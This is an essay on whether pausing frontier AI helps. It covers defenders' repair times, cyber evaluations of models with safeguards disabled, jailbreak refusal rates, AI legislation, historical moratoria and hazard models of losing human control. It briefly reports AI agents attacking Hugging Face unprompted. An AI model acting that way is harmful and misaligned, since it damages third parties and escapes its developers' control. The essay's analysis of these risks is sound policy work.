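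The test makes attacks look easier than they would be in practice. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that stop the public version from helping with attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware instead. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the tasks rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite". The best defences still seem to hold against GPT-6 Astra, though few organisations have them.

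### Repairs that take years

Software is the favourable case, because a patch costs nothing to copy. Defenders of physical systems have to buy, install or manufacture something.

Components of the control systems in power stations, waterworks and factories last 10 to 15 years, according to NIST, the American standards institute, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). If operators replace equipment at an even pace, they will have replaced only 13% to 20% of it by then. They can protect old equipment sooner by disconnecting it from the internet, and AI can help them find weak points. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a programme that brings Claude to the defenders of industrial systems through 11 specialist firms. The programme started in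 October, six months after Project Glasswing.

Defenders can sometimes patch a flaw in cryptographic software quickly, but replacing an encryption method takes far longer because every program and device that uses it has to change. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers patched their code within weeks. By contrast, in 2025 the NCSC asked organisations to replace encryption that a future quantum computer could break, and gave them until 2035 to finish. It wants them to list where they use such encryption by 2028 and deal with the most important systems by 2031. If an AI system found a way to break a common encryption method tomorrow, defenders would have to do much the same work with far less warning.

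In biology, one defence is to check orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus by post. A White House framework of April 2024 gave companies that sell to federally funded researchers until October 2026 to start checking for dangerous sequences as short as 50 letters, down from 200. In May 2025, the next administration ordered a rewrite of the framework.

Protective equipment takes time to manufacture. In March 2020, American health officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require about 3.5 billion respirator masks in a year, and the national stockpile held roughly 1% of that. The manufacturer 3M was aiming to raise its worldwide output to 2 billion a year. Even at that rate, and with no other customers, the company would have needed 21 months to make 3.5 billion.

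The table shows how much of each job defenders could do during a halt if they worked at an even pace.

| Work | Total time | Done in six weeks | Done in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a network to Zero Energy's standard | 5 months | 28% | all |
| Make 3.5 billion masks | 21 months | 7% | 57% |
| Introduce stricter DNA screening | 30 months | 5% | 40% |
| Replace encryption methods | 10 years | 1% | 10% |
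| Replace industrial control equipment | 10–15 years | 1% | 7–10% |

Assuming that protection grows at an even pace is a simplification. Half a stock of masks protects half as many people, but a partly finished screening system may protect nobody, because a buyer can order from a company that does not screen. For most of this work, a halt of a few weeks makes no noticeable difference. A year's delay helps somewhat, and it helps more if governments use the year to build factories or pass rules that they would otherwise have put off.

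AI companies also have to protect their model weights, which is the one slow task they control. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for its six-week delay. EconoTimes reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved sensitive models to restricted computing clusters. It isn't clear how much of this Anthropic did before the delay. The number of repairs also doesn't show how secure the weights are now, because a thief needs only one way in. In 2024 the research institute RAND concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would require much more investment over the coming years. Six weeks may be enough for a company to fix known flaws and move its most sensitive models, but probably not to keep out a determined state.

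### Stopping training or holding back release

A training halt leaves existing models in place, and open-weight models continue to improve unless their developers join the halt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models as preparation time for defenders. That lag shrank from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months by July 2026.

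Glasswing's partners had roughly that long. They received Mythos Preview on 7 April, and 211 days later, on 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI considers that model comparable in cyberattacks to the later Claude Mythos 5, so anyone with enough computing power could now run a model that was probably at least as good at hacking as the one the partners had started with.

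A halt has another disadvantage, which is that it withholds stronger models from defenders too. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. What helps defenders most is a head start:

*head start = date when attackers get a capability − date when defenders get it*

A training halt delays defenders' and attackers' access to the next model by the same amount. It gives defenders more time to repair the flaws they already know about, but no advantage with that model. If a company instead trains the model and gives it to defenders while holding back general release, it delays only attackers' access.

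Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the program's maintainers can fix 50 a week. If they get the model 12 weeks before everybody else, they can fix 600, which leaves 400 for attackers to use. If the developer instead delays training by 12 weeks and then releases the model to everyone at once, the maintainers have only an older model during those weeks. Mozilla's experience suggests that an older model might find a tenth as many flaws, or 100. The maintainers could fix all of those, which would leave 900 for attackers to use.

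By this reckoning, early access is better than a training halt for any software whose maintainers can keep up with the reports. Mozilla clearly could, but most volunteers could not and would benefit more from money and staff than from either kind of delay. In Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, security experts make a similar point about Anthropic's October decision to offer its models to more defenders. They say AI speeds up the search for bugs, but repairs remain the bottleneck.

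A hold on release also gives the company time to strengthen the model's safeguards. Before OpenAI released Astra, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests at release, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt were independent, eight would give a better than even chance of success. This overstates the attacker's chances, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI can watch for suspicious accounts, but safeguards like these still slow attackers down more than they keep them out.

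Supporters of a training halt can reply that stronger models make attackers more capable. If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol, none of its models could have broken into the Zero Energy network, even with safeguards off, and the network's owner would have been safe from them without repairing anything. After OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a network that followed much of the standard advice was no longer secure, and defenders now have to find and fix weaknesses that no earlier model could use.

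Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an automated attack fails, but a faulty automated repair can shut down a hospital's computers. Defenders may therefore be slower than attackers even if both get the same model at the same time. That strengthens the case for giving defenders the model first, but it also means a head start of a few months may achieve less than you would expect from the number of flaws found.

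The 1,000-flaw example assumes that nobody steals the model. If a thief copies the weights in the first week of the hold, the maintainers have fixed only 50 flaws and the thief can use the other 950. If the company had delayed training instead, there would be no new model to steal yet. Each organisation with early access also gives attackers another place to try to steal an account, though a stolen account is less damaging than stolen weights because the company can close it. A release hold also doesn't protect against models that attack unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face.

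Fist and Khan see no similar advantage for defenders in biology. Safeguards there would have to hold for the years it takes to build up physical protection. If open-weight models reach the same level in biology within months, neither holding back one company's model nor a halt that open-weight developers do not join will give defenders those years.

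## What politics and law can do in the time

Legislators work more slowly than auditors or most software maintainers, but they can debate a bill while companies go on training. The law needs to take effect before the capability it should control arrives, so a pause helps only if the capability would otherwise come first and the pause is long enough to reverse that order.

### From proposal to force

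Four recent AI laws give an idea of the usual speed.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Applies from | Proposal to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | by early 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | about a year or more |
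| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 months |

California's SB 53 became law the fastest, but Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed exactly a year before signing SB 53. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost two years. SB 53 also requires less, since it makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't limit what they may train.

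New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months after it was introduced. The governor then took six months to negotiate changes and sign it, and companies got another year to prepare. Illinois has the first state law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits start only in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

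The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so lawmakers had to add them later. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed some of them to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The EU needed eight months to agree on that amendment, which took effect six days before the original deadline.

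Of the measures discussed earlier, only a strict compute cap, which delays TED-AI by about a year, gives enough time for a law like SB 53 to go from proposal to taking effect. Anthropic's late training run and 14-day rule together delay TED-AI by about a month, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by at most five months.

### Ordering a slowdown at once

A government might act without the legislature. In August the AI Futures Project argued that the US government could order American companies to slow down immediately, with hardly any preparation. The group doesn't work out the legal basis. It mentions the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, as a possible way to restrict the supply of compute, and it concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress.

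A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's post disputes the claim. The commenter isn't a legal authority, but much of the argument is easy to check. No federal statute mentions training runs or the allocation of compute, so the government would have to stretch an existing one to cover them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is one possible legal basis for a pause. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine that Congress must speak clearly on major questions, so the commenter goes a little far in reading the ruling as a broad warning against new uses of old emergency laws. A simpler problem is that the act covers threats that come largely from abroad, while a domestic pause would restrict American companies.

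The Defense Production Act fits somewhat better, because it allows the president to allocate materials and facilities. The commenter objects that Congress wrote it to increase factory production, and that courts may not accept an order that limits what data centres do. The one precedent in AI is the executive order of October 2023, which used the act to make companies report their largest training runs. Although the order demanded only information, the Commerce Department took almost a year to propose a detailed reporting rule, and had not finished it when the next president revoked the order in January 2025.

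An agency usually must publish a draft rule, collect comments, answer them and publish a final version. The commenter estimates this takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies can sue. Agencies may skip the comments in an emergency, but the resulting rules are vulnerable in court. In 2021 the Labor Department took eight weeks to write an emergency rule on vaccination and testing at work. An appeals court suspended it the day after publication, and the Supreme Court blocked it two months later. A court could stop even a six-week pause before it had achieved anything.

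The alternative is a new statute. The commenter expects four to six years from the first draft to an enforceable rule, and points out that even the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting took about eight months after Enron collapsed. The commenter gives 15 months for the Dodd-Frank Act on banking, but it became law 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. Another reader replied that Congress can pass a bill within days in an acute emergency. In 2008 it approved $700 billion to rescue the banks 13 days after the Treasury asked for the money.

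An estimate of four to six years is probably too pessimistic for a simple pause, because Congress can write a prohibition that takes effect as soon as it is signed, without an agency rule. The estimate is more realistic for a compute cap, which needs definitions and auditors. In either case, the delay before the vote depends on whether Congress sees an emergency.

A court would be much less likely to overturn an order if no company wanted to challenge it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to slow down, and the government also has informal influence over companies. One reader claims that it already stops them from releasing models it considers a security risk, without a law authorising it to do so. An order with a weak legal basis might therefore hold for some time among companies that welcome it, but it would be least reliable against a company determined to continue.

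### Amodei's principles and the White House accord

Amodei wants Congress to write the missing statute. His November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains in more detail:

1. Risk assessment. Companies assess every frontier model when its training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents.
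2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outside assessors work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do in banks.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. This is the waiting period, for which Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days.
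5. Pacing the frontier. An agency blocks the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh thinks the essay's second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, and that this is its most far-reaching idea. In June, Amodei asked only for a power to block the deployment of dangerous models, modelled on aviation safety, and warned against stricter rules that got ahead of the evidence. Five months later, he wanted the government to be able to stop training as well.

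The principles are an outline without a timetable. In June he wrote that Congress can take several years to act and the first policy measures were already at least a year behind the technology. States may be faster, which is one reason he wants federal law to set a minimum that they can exceed. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

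A federal law could also slow regulation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, not yet formally introduced, called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which is longer than any of the delays estimated for a domestic halt. If it passed with weak federal rules, it would stop the states, which legislate fastest, from regulating model development for the entire time a pause had gained.

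So far the federal response has been voluntary. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

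The accord shows that politics can move quickly when no one has to vote, define terms or impose penalties. It helps auditors because the signatories have publicly accepted outside evaluation, but it does not limit training.

### California's SB 27

California may be the first to legislate for a slowdown. When the new session opened on 7 December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, also called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

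| Date | What starts under SB 27 |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Compute cap and waiting period |
| July 2027 | The state's emergency services office may set other limits on progress or a minimum of compute for safety |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the companies' compute reports |

The bill's cap covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. During the waiting period, they may still use a new model for safety and security work. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the waiting period blank. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the sponsors, say that "quite optimistically" the bill might buy a year or so.

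April is 115 days after the bill's introduction, and the session doesn't start in earnest until 4 January (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A Californian law normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year. To take effect sooner, it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. This is possible, since Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in the last legislature. A governor who takes office in January would also have to sign it.

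If the bill instead follows the path of SB 53, the governor will sign it in the autumn and it will apply from January 2028. Kokotajlo's median date for SAR is May 2027, so a halt would have to delay SAR by about eight months for the law to take effect first. Of the measures discussed earlier, only a strict compute cap is expected to delay it that long. But the bill is supposed to introduce that cap, so unless companies adopt one voluntarily, legislators will have to pass the bill without the extra time a cap would give them.

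Enforcement also comes late, because for the first 18 months of the cap nobody outside a company has to verify its figures and the regulator has no power to audit them. Lifland and colleagues also point out that each developer can choose how to count its operations, and that a start-up could do research with a developer's newest model and pass the results back. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines for each violation and each day of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is more. That percentage is still unspecified, and it will decide whether the fines matter to companies of this size.

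Some of this could improve before a vote, but each improvement takes time, and a stricter bill gives opponents more to attack. Verification that is ready by 2028 would help with a slowdown that lasts for years but would do little for the first slowdown.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises AB 1, introduced the same day as Becker's bill, as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. He expects it to pass in a similar form. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package introduced that day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns.

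### How fast positions changed

SB 27 came a little over four months after AI employees published their letter asking for the means to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agree | 46 |
| 23 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence | 57 |
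| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 63 |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his five principles | 125 |
| 7 December | California's legislators introduce SB 27 | 132 |

The bill for a federal ban on artificial superintelligence would also create an agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). By mid-September, members of Congress had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

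The letter itself asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The closest result so far is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei credits to the White House. The hotline could help the two governments talk in an emergency, but it is far from a way to verify a slowdown.

The letter's effect is hard to judge because so much else happened in those months. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, AI research was visibly speeding up, and in November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier a bill like SB 27 would have been far outside what politicians were willing to discuss, and he credits events for the change. He also lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcome the new bills. Their support makes it harder to dismiss a slowdown as the idea of people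 who don't understand the technology.

Advocacy groups probably mattered most in turning concern into a written bill. The two groups behind SB 27 had one ready on the first day of the session, with the attorney general's support. Without that preparation, a legislature suddenly willing to act would have spent the first months drafting.

Public opinion changed less than official positions did. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Polls in the spring of 2023 had already found more Americans for a six-month pause than against it, but no pause followed. A majority that cares only mildly about an issue rarely forces a vote on it. Voters' support seems to have become useful once incidents had made the subject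 urgent and sponsors had a bill.

Only what people say and propose has moved this quickly. By early December no legislature had passed a law that would slow AI development, and a federal law would still need the signature of a president who has promised not to "stifle" the technology.

### Attention or relief

A pause could help campaigners by showing that the danger is serious enough for a company to give up weeks in a close race. It could also weaken their case if politicians conclude that the companies are already managing the danger.

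The White House accord had some of the second effect. Basu reports that David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive offered to slow down. A company in that position can choose a halt that does it little harm and present that as restraint.

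There is less evidence about Anthropic's own delay. It didn't stop California's legislators from introducing their bills a week after Amodei announced it, but they had been preparing for much longer. Amodei also demanded binding law in the same announcement, which is probably the best way to keep a voluntary measure from replacing legislation.

A lawyer quoted by Newsweek attributes the growing agreement on pacing to a series of public incidents. If incidents drive attention, a halt that prevented them would let that attention fade. A halt in training would prevent only some of them, because existing models can still cause incidents, as they did in this year's attacks. A pause in the use of those models would lead to fewer incidents, and legislators might then turn to other issues.

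One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* thinks a pause is useful only if people spend it building institutions that reduce risk after it ends. This is a reasonable test for a political pause, because if no bill is in progress, campaigners get only a few more weeks to make the same argument, with less urgency.

### Earlier pauses

Scientists and governments have stopped dangerous work before. Three well-known pauses took place, and one in AI did not.

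| Pause | Length | What it achieved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from July 1974 | 7 months for most experiments, 23 until federal guidelines | Graded safety rules for laboratories | Rules replaced the ban |
| Nuclear tests, from November 1958 | 34 months | Talks, but no treaty | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Gain-of-function funding, from October 2014 | 38 months | A review process for risky projects | Funding resumed under that process |
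| Training of AI beyond GPT-4, proposed in March 2023 | None (6 months requested) | Public attention | It never began |

The DNA moratorium is the most encouraging precedent. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. As far as is known, researchers complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

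Seven months was enough because a small group of experts was writing rules for its own laboratories and had little money at stake. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, wasn't founded until April 1976. AI companies would have to stop work that their investors have already paid for, and they can't confine a dangerous model to a sealed laboratory while customers use it.

The episode also supports the worry that relief can reduce the pressure to legislate. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none of them, partly because the guidelines seemed to work. That turned out well, since the feared accidents did not happen. If the danger had been greater than the scientists believed, the country would have had binding rules only for publicly funded laboratories.

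The second biological pause was slower and narrower. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or easier to transmit. The pause affected only about twenty projects, and roughly half of them later got exemptions. Even so, the government took more than three years to commission a study of the risks, consult its advisers and set up a review process. In May 2025 another administration suspended funding for such research again and ordered new rules.

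This pause was easy to enforce because the government was paying for the work. It doesn't have that control over AI companies that raise their own money. But the time officials needed is still relevant to AI. If a review process for a few dozen experiments took 38 months to prepare, one for frontier AI will not be ready in six weeks unless people have designed most of it beforehand.

The nuclear test moratorium is the closest parallel to an AI pause between rival states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They could not agree on how to detect small underground explosions or how many inspections to allow. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion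 ever set off. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume tests in the atmosphere.

The Soviet Union had used the nuclear test moratorium to prepare, much as an AI company could store up ideas and chips for when a halt ends. The United States had prepared less and took longer to respond. The two countries and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963, almost five years after the talks began and nearly two after the moratorium collapsed. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, which avoided the question of inspections.

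A pause in AI training would be harder to verify than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Other countries could detect a test from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. It is also harder to decide what to stop, because companies can improve a model through many small experiments rather than a single event like a bomb test. And AI models can help to design their successors, which nuclear weapons could not, so AI negotiators perhaps can't take the five years that nuclear negotiators had.

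The 2023 letter asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading company stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

Governments acted soon after the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July and issued an executive order on AI in October, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November. The letter was one of several influences, of which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were probably the largest. The executive order came seven months after the letter, a few weeks after a six-month pause would have ended, and the next president revoked it before the reporting rule was finished.

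## When a delay lowers the risk and when it raises it

While auditors, defenders and legislators use the time a pause gives them, companies keep running their existing models, which can also do harm. A delay therefore lowers the overall risk only if people learn or build enough in the meantime to outweigh the risk from longer exposure to those models. Gan puts this trade-off into a formula, which helps explain why some people want to pause now and others want to wait.

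### Danger per month and danger per step

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which can happen in two ways. State hazard is the danger of using a capable model. The longer the model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) notes.

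Safety knowledge, such as better ways to align and test models, reduces both kinds of danger:

*λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)*

Here λ is the hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe per month. F is the capability index from earlier sections, and the speed is how fast F rises on the climb from Automated Coder to TED-AI. The state hazard h(F) is the hazard per month from a model at level F, and the step hazard k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger from every later model. Adding up λ over the whole climb gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

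In the scenario, a full-speed climb of 18 months has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of 1.39. The two sources each contribute half of the danger, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

These probabilities were chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), says the numbers define "an illustrative scenario". Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%, far below the AI Futures Project's 75%. Only the results about direction and timing are useful, and they also depend on the assumptions.

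### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Suppose that safety research achieves nothing, so S never grows, and that a company pauses for δ months at level F. Step hazard stops during the pause, but the company has to take the same steps afterwards, so the total step hazard doesn't change. State hazard continues the whole time. If development then resumes at its old pace,

*change in H = δ × h(F)*

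This can't be negative, so the pause only adds exposure. A slowdown has the same problem, because the company takes the same steps but spends longer at each level. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a cap that leaves 7.7% of compute for capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A waiting period that causes the same one-year delay raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra months come late, when the models are most dangerous.

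The result changes if the company goes faster after the pause than it would have gone without it. As an earlier section explained, chips keep arriving during a halt, so the company passes through the later levels more quickly and spends less time with the most dangerous models:

*change in H = exposure added while waiting − exposure saved after resuming*

For a 12-month pause at the start of the climb, Gan calculates that waiting adds 0.028 and the faster climb subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, even though nobody has learned anything. For later pauses, the reduction from the faster climb is about the same, but waiting adds more because the company is holding a more dangerous model. The two effects cancel out for a pause that starts at month 12.8, about five months before TED-AI would arrive at full speed, and a pause that starts later raises the risk.

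The figure of 12.8 months is based on the assumptions that the pause lasts a year, safety research produces nothing, compute doubles every six months, and the company uses its full research share as soon as it restarts. Two further assumptions are that step hazard is proportional to speed, so rushing through a step is no more dangerous than taking it slowly, and that the danger ends when TED-AI arrives.

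The break-even date hardly depends on the length of the pause. For a pause of a few weeks, the same formula puts it at about month 13.4. The growth of compute matters more. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, a year-long pause at the start lowers the probability by only about 3 percentage points, and pauses that start after about month 10.7 raise it. These variations follow from Gan's equations but are not in the paper. If compute does not grow at all, every pause without learning raises the risk.

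The months are measured from the arrival of the Automated Coder. In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters still expected that in 2027 or later, so a pause today would be early on this scale.

### What a month of safety research is worth

Most people who want a pause expect safety researchers to use it. Gan values one extra month, leaving aside the effect of new chips, as

*value of a month = m × A − w*

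where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of holding the current model for a month. At the start of the climb, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The knowledge is worth about fifty times what the waiting costs. Later in the climb there is less danger left for new knowledge to reduce, and the current model is more dangerous to hold.

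A one-month pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9 if safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute. That point comes at month 16.7 if the company moves its idle capability compute into safety research, and at month 14.8 if it gives all its compute to customers, in which case researchers learn half as fast as usual.

This calculation can't show that pausing works, because it assumes that safety research is productive. Gan chose the value of m so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is another judgement from the AI Futures Project, about a different policy in which assessors limit each company's risk. Gan assumed that it also applies to a pause.

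Gan tests some of the uncertainty by trying ten versions of how safety research works, for example with research that becomes more productive as models improve. A year-long pause that moves compute into safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. The effect of a waiting period that uses the same year of delay ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. Delay late in the growth of AI capabilities helps when stronger models make safety research more productive, or when the danger continues after TED-AI, so that the extra safety knowledge is still useful.

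### Overhang as a source of danger

In the model, a fast restart is safer than a slow one because it shortens exposure. Critics of pausing believe a fast restart is more dangerous. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay that nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones and correct mistakes as they go. After a jump, the new model may be far beyond anything they have tested.

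Belrose expected a pause to produce such a jump, since most proposals would stop training but not the development of better chips. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and developers can use all of it for training when the pause ends. Governments could lift a pause gradually, but Belrose thought political conflict and pressure from countries that had not paused would make a careful ending unlikely.

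Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that algorithms as well as chips would accumulate during a pause, and that the world would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause, warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

At Belrose's rate, better chips alone give a company only about 15% more compute per dollar after six months, so this part of the objection applies mainly to pauses that last for years. But the number of chips grows much faster than their quality, and in Gan's scenario a company's total compute doubles in those six months.

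The disagreement with Gan is about whether a step is more dangerous when a company takes it faster. If a step taken twice as fast is twice as dangerous, a 12-month pause without any learning raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 points instead of lowering it by 4.7. (The 2.7 figure also follows from Gan's equations but is not in the paper.) To cancel that increase, safety research would have to cut the later danger by about 8%, which takes one month at the rate Gan assumes. So a short overhang is a strong objection to a pause if people learn very little during it, but a much weaker one if they learn at anything like that rate.

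A company can also avoid the jump by limiting its research compute after the pause, as in the replay described earlier. For a pause that lasts years, somebody would have to stop the chips from piling up or control how companies use them afterwards. The AI Futures Project therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction" in its plan for an international agreement.

Belrose also doubts that researchers would learn much during a pause, because they need feedback from strong models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thinks their mostly theoretical work achieved little. A reader replying to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues that hardly anyone has worked on the theory, and that developers can end the pause and proceed slowly if researchers turn out to need stronger models.

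This objection was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. They can now study models that work for days and coordinate attacks in groups. Researchers would still run out of the easier problems if they had to work with the same models for many years.

### The case for waiting

The AI Futures Project would prefer extra time late in the development of AI capabilities, partly because stronger models could then help with safety research. Bostrom makes a similar case in more detail, dividing development into phases by how quickly safety improves. Progress is moderate before human-level AI exists, because researchers can't test their methods on the systems that matter most. Once they have such a system, they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. Bostrom calls the result a "safety windfall", with some weeks or months of very rapid progress and perhaps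 another year of fast progress. Progress then slows as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on an ethical choice about whose interests count, as well as on the expected benefits. He counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and assumes that a successful superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Under those assumptions, building it at once is better than never building it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is no more than 97%. Bostrom notes that counting future generations as well can make even a very long delay worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

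Bostrom's model can nevertheless recommend long waits. The simplest version gives

*best wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 75% and halves every year, the best wait is about four and a half years. If it falls by only 10% a year, the best wait is about 13 years. If it falls by 90% a year, less than two years are enough.

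### Early or late

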